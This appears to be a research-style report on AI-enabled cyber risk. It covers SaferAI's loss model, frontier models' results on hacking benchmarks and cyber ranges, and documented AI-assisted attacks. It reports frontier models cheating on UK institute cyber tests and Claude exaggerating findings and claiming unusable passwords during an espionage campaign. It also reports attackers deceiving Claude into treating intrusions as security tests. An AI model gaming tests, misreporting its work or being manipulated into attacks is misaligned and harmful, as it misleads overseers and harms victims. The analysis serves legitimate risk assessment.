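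Another reason to expect AI advice to matter less for nuclear weapons, at least for small groups, is that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either takes large industrial facilities that only states have built, and a chatbot can't supply the material. It might help a state's engineers work faster, but a trial with novices would not detect that. Radioactive material for a "dirty bomb" is easier to find, because hospitals and industry use it. Such a device would probably kill few people, but cleaning up the contaminated part of a city could be expensive, so it would be more likely to meet a harm threshold based on financial damage than one based on deaths.

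The main expert surveys give no separate five-year probability for AI-enabled chemical, radiological or nuclear attacks. The 21% figure also covers cyberattacks, and the biosecurity forecasts cover only epidemics. The 2022 tournament covered nuclear catastrophe, but not how much AI would contribute to it. Apart from some judgements by security practitioners, there is little to base such an estimate on.

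## A model that turns AI test scores into expected cyberattack losses

Criminals attack computer networks every day, so there are records of how often cyberattacks happen and what they cost, which is not true of biological or nuclear attacks. In December 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, used such records in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The paper splits each kind of attack into parts, estimates how AI would change each part, and multiplies the estimates to get an expected yearly loss in dollars, rather than asking experts how likely a catastrophe is.

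An expected loss is an average over everything that might happen. A figure of $100 million a year could mean a hundred attacks that cost $1 million each or a 0.1% chance of a single attack that costs $100 billion, so the model's results are not probabilities of catastrophe.

### Nine kinds of attack

Attackers, targets and methods can be combined in hundreds of ways. The researchers kept nine combinations that were realistic, mostly common in the past, and likely to become worse with AI. They graded attackers on a five-level scale from RAND:

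| Attacker | Attacks modelled |
|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Using fake emails to divert a company's payments |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data with bought passwords; collecting passwords to sell |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a company's website with traffic; ransomware against smaller firms; ransomware against large firms |
| Leading state hacking units | Sabotage of a small electricity supplier; sabotage of a large one |
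| The strongest states' top-priority operations | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer |

This selection favours familiar attacks. Experts suggested to Murray and colleagues that AI might also enable new ones, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with self-spreading software. The researchers left these out because they expected them to add little to the risk over the next twelve months. That is reasonable for a one-year model but less so for a forecast to 2030.

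### The calculation

For each scenario, the model uses the formula

yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success is itself a product. An attacker has to get into the network, gain control of more of it, find valuable data and so on, and failure at any necessary stage ends the attack. The researchers took the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and estimated each one on the assumption that the previous stage had worked:

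P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 if stage 1 works) × P(stage 3 if stage 2 works) × …

The researchers published a full example for ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attackers target firms with 75 to 250 employees, and they also steal data and threaten to publish it. Without AI, each of the attack's nine stages has a 50% to 90% chance of success, and an attempt has a 6.4% chance of getting through all nine. The researchers estimate that 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year and that each success causes about $0.8 million in damage. The expected loss is therefore 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

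Several of these inputs are rough. The researchers estimated the yearly attempts per group in three ways, which gave 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200. To estimate the number of groups, they assumed there were 700 affiliates (gangs or individuals who attack with ransomware supplied by a larger operator) and repeatedly narrowed them down until they reached ten. At one step, they assumed that 40% of the groups both lock files and steal data. In two of their sources, more than 90% of ransomware cases involved data theft. If most of those attackers also locked files, the estimated yearly loss would more than double.

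As a check, the researchers scaled up the ransoms in this scenario to cover all ransomware gangs. They got about $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million that a tracking firm reported for 2024. But this comparison doesn't test the cost of recovery, which makes up the other four-fifths of the damage in the model.

Outside experts also reviewed the inputs. To test whether reviewers would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues secretly gave one of them false figures and reasons for three of twelve probabilities. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

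### How modest gains multiply

The following example uses invented round numbers and only three stages. AI raises each input by a fifth:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per group each year | 100 | 120 |
| Chance of success at each of three stages | 50% | 60% |
| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | 12.5% | 21.6% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
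| Expected yearly loss | $125 million | $373 million |

The loss triples because there are six inputs (counting each stage separately) and 1.2 to the sixth power is about 3. Each of these changes might reasonably seem minor on its own.

Mistakes multiply in the same way. If AI made no difference, but experts slightly overestimated its effect and raised every input by a fifth, the model's estimate would also triple.

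### From test scores to estimates

To connect the model to AI progress, the researchers reviewed more than twenty cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two to measure what AI can do. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, with difficulty measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies paid rewards. It had no good measure of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks, and an expert checked part of the ranking.

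They then asked experts to suppose that a certain task was the hardest an AI model could solve. On that basis, the experts estimated one part of the attack, such as the probability that a ransomware group with full access to the model would get into a firm's network. The experts had to assume that the model could also solve every easier task, and to consider what else it could probably do. Repeating the question for harder tasks gives a series of estimates, which anyone can use to find the predicted effect of a new model once its score is known.

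However, real models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best system that the researchers found for BountyBench had detected five of 47 flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. The researchers treated it as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, because the five ranks add up to 113, while the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including the 15th would exceed 113. The system had actually solved two of those 14 tasks and three much harder ones. The estimates for "current" AI are therefore for a hypothetical model, and it is hard to say whether it would have been more or less useful to an attacker than the real one.

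Experts gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess for each factor, along with their confidence that the true value lay between the lowest and highest. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, produced a spread of possible losses.

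### Nine human experts and one scenario

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These nine considered only one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms. Even that required 50 estimates from each person in each round, for ten factors at five levels of AI capability. Between the two rounds, superforecasters led an online discussion of the points the experts disagreed on.

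The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of groups and the damage per attack, and they disagreed more as the imagined AI became more capable. This is partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%, while the model doesn't limit how many people might become criminals. A stage that already works 70% of the time can improve by at most 30 percentage points. If all five technical stages that the experts estimated became certain to succeed, the chance of a successful attack would rise about ninefold.

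The experts also disagreed about how crime works. Some thought AI would bring in new gangs by reducing the skill required. Others replied that skill was not the main barrier, because established ransomware operators want newcomers to have money and a reputation. One operator asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about whether gangs would make more attempts. AI could speed up the most time-consuming technical work, but a gang might not want to attack more often if that made it easier to catch.

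Some answers were odd. One expert's estimate was a third of the value without AI, and another gave identical answers for every level of capability. Experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average did not reliably give wider ranges, so some were probably overconfident. With only nine experts, a few such answers can change the result considerably.

### Simulated experts

Collecting human estimates for all nine scenarios would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other eight. They asked it for estimates from the point of view of each of five professional profiles, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

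Both human and simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared directly. The simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the humans', but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If two factors are both 70% too low, their product is 91% too low. The human experts expected AI to increase the total loss far more than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons by over ten times as much. The humans' average was higher than the middle half of their own simulated outcomes because a minority of very high values pulled it up.

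It isn't clear which group was closer to the truth, but there are reasons not to trust the simulated experts too much. They agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because all five were the same model. They also sometimes predicted less harm from more capable AI. For example, their most likely estimate of the share of victims who pay was 34% with late-2025 AI but 30% with much better AI.

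*Scalable Delphi* provides some support for the general approach. It repeated the ransomware estimates with simulated panels based on two other models, and the panels agreed with the human experts on most factors. The largest gaps were again in open-ended quantities. One consistent gap came from an ambiguous question, and rewording the question closed it. The simulated panels also predicted AI systems' scores on security benchmarks, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 for the two leading models, though predicting a test score from other test scores is much easier than predicting crime. The paper is not fully independent of the SaferAI study, because one of its two authors worked on both.

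### What the model predicts

The AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was larger for a hypothetical AI that had saturated the benchmarks, meaning it could reliably solve every task on them. Scores have risen since the study, so its estimates for saturated benchmarks are becoming more relevant than those for late 2025. The method would need harder tests to estimate the effect of AI more capable than that.

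Email fraud had the largest increase at 2025 levels. The model's results didn't show AI mainly helping either amateurs or professionals, and no single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios. There was also no clear sign that AI would let ransomware gangs move from smaller firms to large ones.

The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large firms, where current AI appeared to reduce losses. The rationale given by the simulated experts was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. This effect seems unlikely to last, because attackers could stop using tools that didn't help.

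Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause. The values without AI often had lopsided ranges, with a small chance of very high numbers, while the simulated experts tended to give narrow, even ranges. Suppose the best guess for the number of gangs is 10, with limits of 1 and 40. The study's formula for the average, (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6, then gives 13.5. If the simulated experts keep the best guess of 10 but give limits of 5 and 15, the average falls to 10, about a quarter lower, even though the best guess hasn't changed. The same effect may have hidden some of the increase in the other scenarios, so the count of seven out of nine is not a reliable measure of how widely AI helps attackers.

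The ranges for the estimated losses are very wide. For ransomware against smaller firms, the simulated experts put the most likely loss at about $103 million a year with late-2025 AI and $196 million with AI that saturates the benchmarks. But the 90% range for late-2025 AI ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion.

The researchers "do not recommend making use of the exact numbers" for decisions. They think comparisons are more useful, for example for deciding which attacks to defend against first. This is reasonable, because someone can have good reasons to think that AI will double what each gang does without knowing whether there are five gangs or fifty. The comparisons between scenarios are less well supported, since eight of the nine scenarios depend entirely on the simulated experts.

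The model also assumes that attackers have full access to AI without working safeguards and that defenders don't improve their protection in response. Both assumptions inflate its loss estimates. But it is likely to underestimate losses if a few enormous attacks do most of the damage, because the experts estimated averages and people find it hard to allow for rare extremes. It can't give a figure for all cybercrime, because each scenario is narrow.

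### Do the benchmarks track real attacks?

The most serious weakness is the inference from test scores to crime. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people, yet the largest increase at 2025 levels was for email fraud. The simulated experts justified that increase by citing existing models' ability to write personalised messages and research targets. The estimate seems to reflect general knowledge about AI much more than BountyBench scores.

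The link is just as weak for extortion. The researchers tied the chance that a victim pays to Cybench because its code-breaking puzzles might indicate how well an attacker could lock the files. They acknowledge that neither benchmark suits this purpose. The human experts disagreed strongly about whether an AI good at hacking would also be good at negotiating, and some pointed out that payment often depends on company policy.

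In the discussion below SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the researchers agreed that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of their approach. They are working on adding other evidence, including results from cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing attack skills) and records of real incidents. This should help, but someone will still have to judge what each result means for crime. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop report published in September 2026, nevertheless describes the approach as one of two methodological foundations for modelling AI risks.

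### Asking about the parts or the whole

One critic in that discussion thought it would be better to describe a new AI model to experts in detail and ask them directly how much damage it would do. Experts could then consider effects that a model misses when it treats its factors as independent and simply multiplies them. If attacks became very profitable, many more people might attempt them. If losses grew, firms would spend more on defence, and governments might intervene. Defenders could also use AI to find and repair flaws before anyone exploited them.

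SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and interpret them more consistently. People answering a broad question may each imagine a different scenario. The researchers also cited studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which estimating the parts gave better results than estimating the whole, but accepted that these might not apply to AI. Their main argument was that an explicit structure makes disagreements clear.

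The critic was not persuaded. If experts agree on every part but would disagree about the total, the uncertainty has only moved into the formula, which the organisers chose and the experts might reject. The researchers conceded that their model's biggest drawback is probably that it is static. They said they would like to ask both kinds of question and compare the answers, but have not yet had the time or money.

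The critic is probably right about accuracy. Nothing in the study shows that its totals are more accurate than an expert's direct guess, and the tenfold differences between human and simulated experts are a reason to doubt them. But the researchers are right that their estimates are easier to examine. A reader who thinks that 90% of ransomware gangs both steal and lock data can replace the study's 40% and recalculate the loss, but can't do the same with the 21% from the survey of 272 experts.

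An explicit model also makes predictions that can be tested. According to Murray and colleagues, one of their ransomware models predicts that once AI saturates BountyBench, the number of attacks per group will rise enough for security companies to notice. The simulated experts expected a smaller change for smaller firms, from 200 attempts a year to about 250. Attack records might eventually show which prediction is closer, although it will be difficult to separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. The researchers also hope to publish predictions before controlled trials of how much AI helps with hacking, which would be a cleaner test.

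## What AI systems can do in cyber tests

SaferAI's loss model included a hypothetical AI that could solve every task on two cybersecurity benchmarks. A real model solved every task on one of them, Cybench, about four months after the study appeared. By December 2026, OpenAI's best models could break into a well-protected simulated company network without human help, although their safeguards were switched off and no security team was responding.

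### Benchmark tasks

The hardest of Cybench's hacking puzzles took teams of human experts nearly 25 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved just over 17% of the puzzles, according to AI World. The best models solved about 55% in late 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic ran 35 of the puzzles on its Claude Mythos Preview, leaving out five because of technical constraints, and the model solved all 35 at the first attempt, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the model's system card.

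On the second benchmark, BountyBench, late-2025 models found 12.5% of the original 40 flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from six newer tests of similar skills for the model the company released that September. It says OpenAI dropped two older tests because they had become too easy for models.

One of the newer tests, ExploitBench, covers 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. A model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of the software. Claude Mythos 5 scored 78% in June, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tested.

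That 100% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model gets five attempts at each flaw and needs only one complete success for full marks. OpenAI also suspects that Astra remembered some flaws from its training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw but got full marks by exploiting another it remembered in the same software. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported, so memory can't explain all of its progress.

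Astra scored only 42.4% on another test, ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. ExploitGym has 869 tasks, gives no marks for partial progress, and requires the model to use the intended flaw. That last rule is useful because models try to cheat. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined did so on its cyber tasks, as reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If graders miss the cheating, a high score may partly measure skill at exploiting the test.

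The table compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released a few months earlier. The last three rows come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI to test the model.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (best of four attempts) | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 4.5% | 45.5% |
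| FrontierCyber | Attack real software and devices | 15% | 38% |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out an attack with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion tasks | Avoid detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra improved greatly at everything except evasion, the skill that matters most when someone is watching the network.

### Unknown flaws in real software

A zero-day is a flaw that a product's makers don't know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. Zero-days are valuable to attackers because no update protects against them. They are also useful for testing AI models, since a model can't have read about them.

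Claude Mythos Preview gave the first clear sign that models had become good at finding software flaws. LeoDex reports that Mozilla credited it with discovering more than 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. According to AI World, it also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic says that a later model, Mythos 5.1, matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests and substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them.

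FrontierCyber is a more systematic measure. Irregular gives a model current software or hardware and a goal, such as reading protected data, without planting a flaw or suggesting a method of attack. Some tasks require a zero-day, while others can be solved with a known flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 tasks, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra found new flaws in a widely used database, a browser component and a modern phone. The browser result is heavily qualified because Irregular had switched off the sandbox, which normally stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer.

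Irregular graded the tasks by expected difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, so the grades do not very reliably predict which tasks a model can solve. It solved none of the seven "elite" tasks. If these were no harder for Astra than the hard ones, it would have only about a 3% chance of failing all seven, so they probably do show a real limit to its ability.

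In two more demanding tests, OpenAI's own experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system with their usual protections. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra had the source code and could run up to 64 helper agents at once. It broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. Adapting the attack to it took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

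### Cyber ranges

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine such skills into a complete attack. AISI's first widely reported range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. The attacker starts with network access, and the designers placed a chain of weaknesses for it to find.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. At that point, no model had completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview then completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten.

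AISI then built harder ranges. Its hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate networks for office work, management and research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The designers followed many recommended defensive practices and did not deliberately include a route for an attacker. A model starts with a connection to the network but no password, and is told only to gain administrative control of the research network.

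AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results, which Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, report in more detail:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
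| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for the success rate against Zero Energy. However, twelve attacks on one network are much weaker evidence about other networks than one attack on each of twelve networks would be. CyScenarioBench provides some of that variety with ten scenarios. Astra completed nine of them at least once, but succeeded in only 59% of attempts on average.

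The low cost may matter as much as the success rate. In SaferAI's scenario for ransomware against smaller firms, each gang makes 200 attempts a year. At $168 each, 200 runs would cost about $34,000, while a single successful attack does about $0.8 million in damage. The comparison is rough, because Zero Energy is not a typical small firm and a ransomware attack involves more than taking over a network. Still, the price of using a model would not deter such a gang.

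### The length of task a model can complete

AISI also measures progress by the length of tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long a skilled person would need. This length is called the time horizon. In November 2025, AISI estimated that it was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, AISI's estimate of the doubling time at 80% reliability was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the faster trend predicted, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. METR's results at the time implied that the time horizon for software tasks in general was doubling every 4.2 months.

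Small differences in doubling time greatly change a five-year forecast. Doubling every eight months produces about 180-fold growth in five years, and doubling every 4.7 months produces about 7,000-fold growth. Nobody knows whether either trend will last, but an expert who forecast 2030 from the November estimate would have expected a far weaker attacker than one who used the February estimate.

The measurements also have an upper limit, because once a model solves most of the longest tasks in a test, researchers can no longer tell how long a task it could complete. AISI uses 95 short, self-contained tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4.

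Tests can also understate a model's capability by limiting how much it reads and writes. AISI based its February estimate on a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, or 29 times as many. A well-funded attacker would have no reason to stop at AISI's limit.

### Expectations that no longer hold

AISI revised its estimate of an eight-month doubling time after three months. Models that spring then improved faster than its new estimate predicted. AI models also beat the Zero Energy range sooner than its builders had planned for. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

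Forecasts that assume AI can assist with a cyberattack but can't run one are out of date. In spring 2026 it was still reasonable to think that models could find flaws but would need a person to plan the attack. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that GPT-5.5 could write exploits but struggled with decisions, which it called the hardest part of hacking. In mid-2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol could find flaws and parts of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. Within months, GPT-6 Astra was able to carry out such an attack without help.

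One expert in the MIT and Queensland survey thought that by 2030, agents might overcome any digital security problem that anyone can solve today. Irregular's elite tasks remain unsolved, and it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The forecast could still come true, since it has more than three years to run and the models closed much of the gap in the first year.

### What the tests leave out

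The tests' most important omission is a defender who responds. AISI says its earlier ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but neither people nor AI systems responded to signs of an attack. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an attentive security team time to disconnect a machine or cancel a stolen password. Irregular's evasion result suggests that Astra would often attract attention. If the model had a 52% chance of avoiding detection at each of three stages of an attack, it would get through all three unnoticed only 14% of the time.

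Many organisations don't respond to alerts, however. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that human testers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA got into both organisations they targeted. A water facility quickly isolated them, but a government body failed to act on its own security alerts. Zero Energy may be a fairly realistic test for organisations like that government body.

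Zero Energy is also unusual in that it is small and has no cloud services, real users or outdated equipment. The lack of users and old equipment can make the attack harder, because real employees can be tricked into giving away passwords and forgotten old machines are often the easiest way in. On the other hand, AISI switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach protected internal services directly, without first taking over the computers that faced the outside. Correcting this mistake might lengthen the attack or stop it, and only new runs can show which.

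Success in the test also required much less than a successful attack by a criminal or a hostile state would. The models only had to obtain the administrator's credentials, not find valuable data, negotiate a ransom, or damage machinery without being caught. An attacker who took over one company's network would also need many more steps to cause the $100 billion in losses that counted as a catastrophe in the MIT and Queensland survey.

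A test network stays the same while a model attacks it, but real defenders can use the same models to improve their networks. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for mistakes in a test copy of its cloud platform, and found and fixed several. After breaking the browser and the operating system, GPT-6 Astra also reported the flaws it had used and wrote fixes for them. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a British government account of using such models for defence, cautions that simulated environments give only a limited understanding of the real world.

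Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers depends largely on how fast defenders install fixes. Axios described finding and exploiting flaws as much easier than fixing them. A browser maker can send an update to most users within days, but a hospital or factory may run the same equipment for years without updating it. Attackers can also use each published fix to learn where the flaw was.

### Help for human attackers

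These tests measure what a model can do alone. Unlike Active Site's biology study, none of them randomly assigns people to work with or without a model. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and OpenAI deliberately kept its experts from contributing. OpenAI based its cyber rating on benchmarks and expert-led tests of the model, not on a controlled trial of uplift.

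The lack of such a trial matters less here than it would in biology, because an AI agent can carry out a cyberattack itself. A beginner who can describe a goal in one sentence to an unrestricted copy of GPT-6.2 Astra can probably achieve roughly what the model achieves alone. For a task like Zero Energy, that would be an enormous uplift.

A trial could still measure how much a person steering the model would improve its results. AISI thinks a person could improve them, but nobody can infer by how much from the model's score. Skilled attackers might gain a lot by correcting the model's mistakes, or very little if it rarely makes any. A trial could also include the parts of a crime that these tests omit, such as choosing a victim, staying hidden and getting paid. A beginner who can take over a network might still fail at these.

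### Risk ratings and restricted access

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit zero-days in many hardened, critical systems without human help or, given only a general goal, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI had treated its models as "High", the level below, since February 2026. GPT-6 Astra was the first model rated "Critical", and GPT-6.2 Astra has the same rating.

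AISI says that Zero Energy supports the Critical rating for both models, but Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. These findings are compatible because "hardened" covers a wide range of protection. Zero Energy was better protected than most test networks but lacked a security team and some standard Windows defences. The evidence for the second condition is therefore good, though it comes mostly from one network. For the first condition, OpenAI described success against one browser and one operating system, and extending that to "many" critical systems requires some extrapolation.

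OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. The public version blocks the creation of exploits, and OpenAI gives approved security workers fuller access. On prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate monitoring software is supposed to catch requests that get past the model. The Zero Energy results indicate what an attacker could gain by stealing the model or defeating its safeguards, but they don't apply to the public version.

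Anthropic has kept its strongest cyber models from the public since April, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders and makers of critical software. In the next generation, the public Fable 5 blocks high-risk cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 lacks those blocks and is offered to a small number of trusted partners. Google also reserves its most cyber-capable configuration of Gemini 3.8 Flash for a separate level of access, according to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the results don't show how Google's newer Gemini 4 or Anthropic's latest Claude models compare. AISI expects to test other companies' models later.

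Restrictions of this kind work only until someone releases an equally capable open model, one whose weights anyone can download. In AISI's 2025 tests, open models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. AISI warns that these results can't be used to predict whether open models will match the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models followed eight months behind, they would reach Mythos Preview's level around the end of 2026 and GPT-6 Astra's in about May 2027.

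## AI in recorded cyberattacks

GPT-6.2 Astra took over its test network with nobody trying to stop it, whereas criminals and spies face defenders. Attackers also don't publish their methods, so outsiders learn what AI contributed to a real attack only if a victim, government, AI company or security firm finds out and discloses it.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to mid-November 2026 in which attackers used or may have used AI. In 197, AI assisted a person, for example by imitating someone's voice on the phone. In 67 it worked semi-autonomously, and in 25 it ran on its own. Most early cases were modest. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that five hacking groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had used ChatGPT, mainly for research, translation and help with code. Such groups could have done most of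 this without AI, though more slowly.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described a much more ambitious operation. A group that Anthropic believes works for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a "handful" of the attacks succeeded.

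People chose the targets and built the software that divided the work among several copies of Claude. They also misled Claude into treating the attacks as legitimate security tests. Claude looked for weaknesses, broke in, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. People approved the main steps, such as starting to exploit the weaknesses, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

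Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It infers this from the speed and pattern of the requests but doesn't define a unit of work. In the example, Claude's share would be about 96% if work were measured by time, but less than half if it were measured by the number of important decisions. "Tactical" work also excludes choosing the targets and building the software.

Even an exact figure for AI's share of the work would not measure uplift, because AI could do 90% of the work in break-ins that a human team could have carried out without it. These attackers were well funded and relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools, so they could probably have broken into a few of the organisations anyway. Attacking about 30 without AI would have taken many more people, so AI probably helped mainly by increasing the number of targets. Anthropic also argues that less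 experienced groups might now be able to mount similar attacks, but a campaign by a professional group is weak evidence for that.

Several security researchers were sceptical of Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attackers, such as their server addresses, which other companies could have used to look for the same group and check the account. Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get so much more out of a model than its ordinary users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it sells Claude to defenders and ended its account by urging them to use AI.

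The missing traces remain a serious gap. Tentler's objection has become weaker because models have since completed whole attacks on test networks, although these models are far more capable than Claude was in September 2025. Anthropic's account also includes unflattering details about Claude, which often exaggerated its findings, claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, which reduced the time it saved them.

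### Criminal and state attacks in 2026

A year later, one hacker used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attack, which Reuters first reported. It began on 25 September and lasted several weeks. After launching the agents, the hacker had nothing more to do. The agents got into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. The hacker used models from DeepSeek and Anthropic and spent about $5,000 in total, or $50 for each company breached.

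The simulated experts in SaferAI's loss model expected much better AI to raise a ransomware gang's yearly attempts only from 200 to about 250. The hacker in this case tried six times as many targets as such a gang does in a year. Trying to get into a website is a much smaller job than a full ransomware attack, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they still suggest that the simulated experts underestimated how easily AI can multiply attempts.

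Attackers might have breached some of the 100 companies without AI. Criminals have used automatic scanners for decades to try known weaknesses on thousands of sites. AI agents can also adapt when a standard method fails. To measure how much that ability added, someone would have to run an ordinary scanner against the same 1,200 sites. The harm is also uncertain, because a breach can expose a company's most valuable data or nothing important.

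An October attack on OpenCode, an AI coding platform, caused clearer losses, but the evidence that AI was involved is weaker. The platform's founder wrote that an autonomous model had been attacking it nonstop for 48 hours. According to Forlini, the attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of users and spent their money, and some lost as much as $1,700.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with this plan, while Google's *Read our new report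 on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that its discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack. The software's makers have since fixed the flaw.

Google had high confidence that criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, but it inferred this from clues in the code. It could not identify the model, although it thought Claude Mythos unlikely, according to Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit*. People found and exploited zero-days long before AI could, so the attack could in principle have been done without AI, though this particular group may have needed it.

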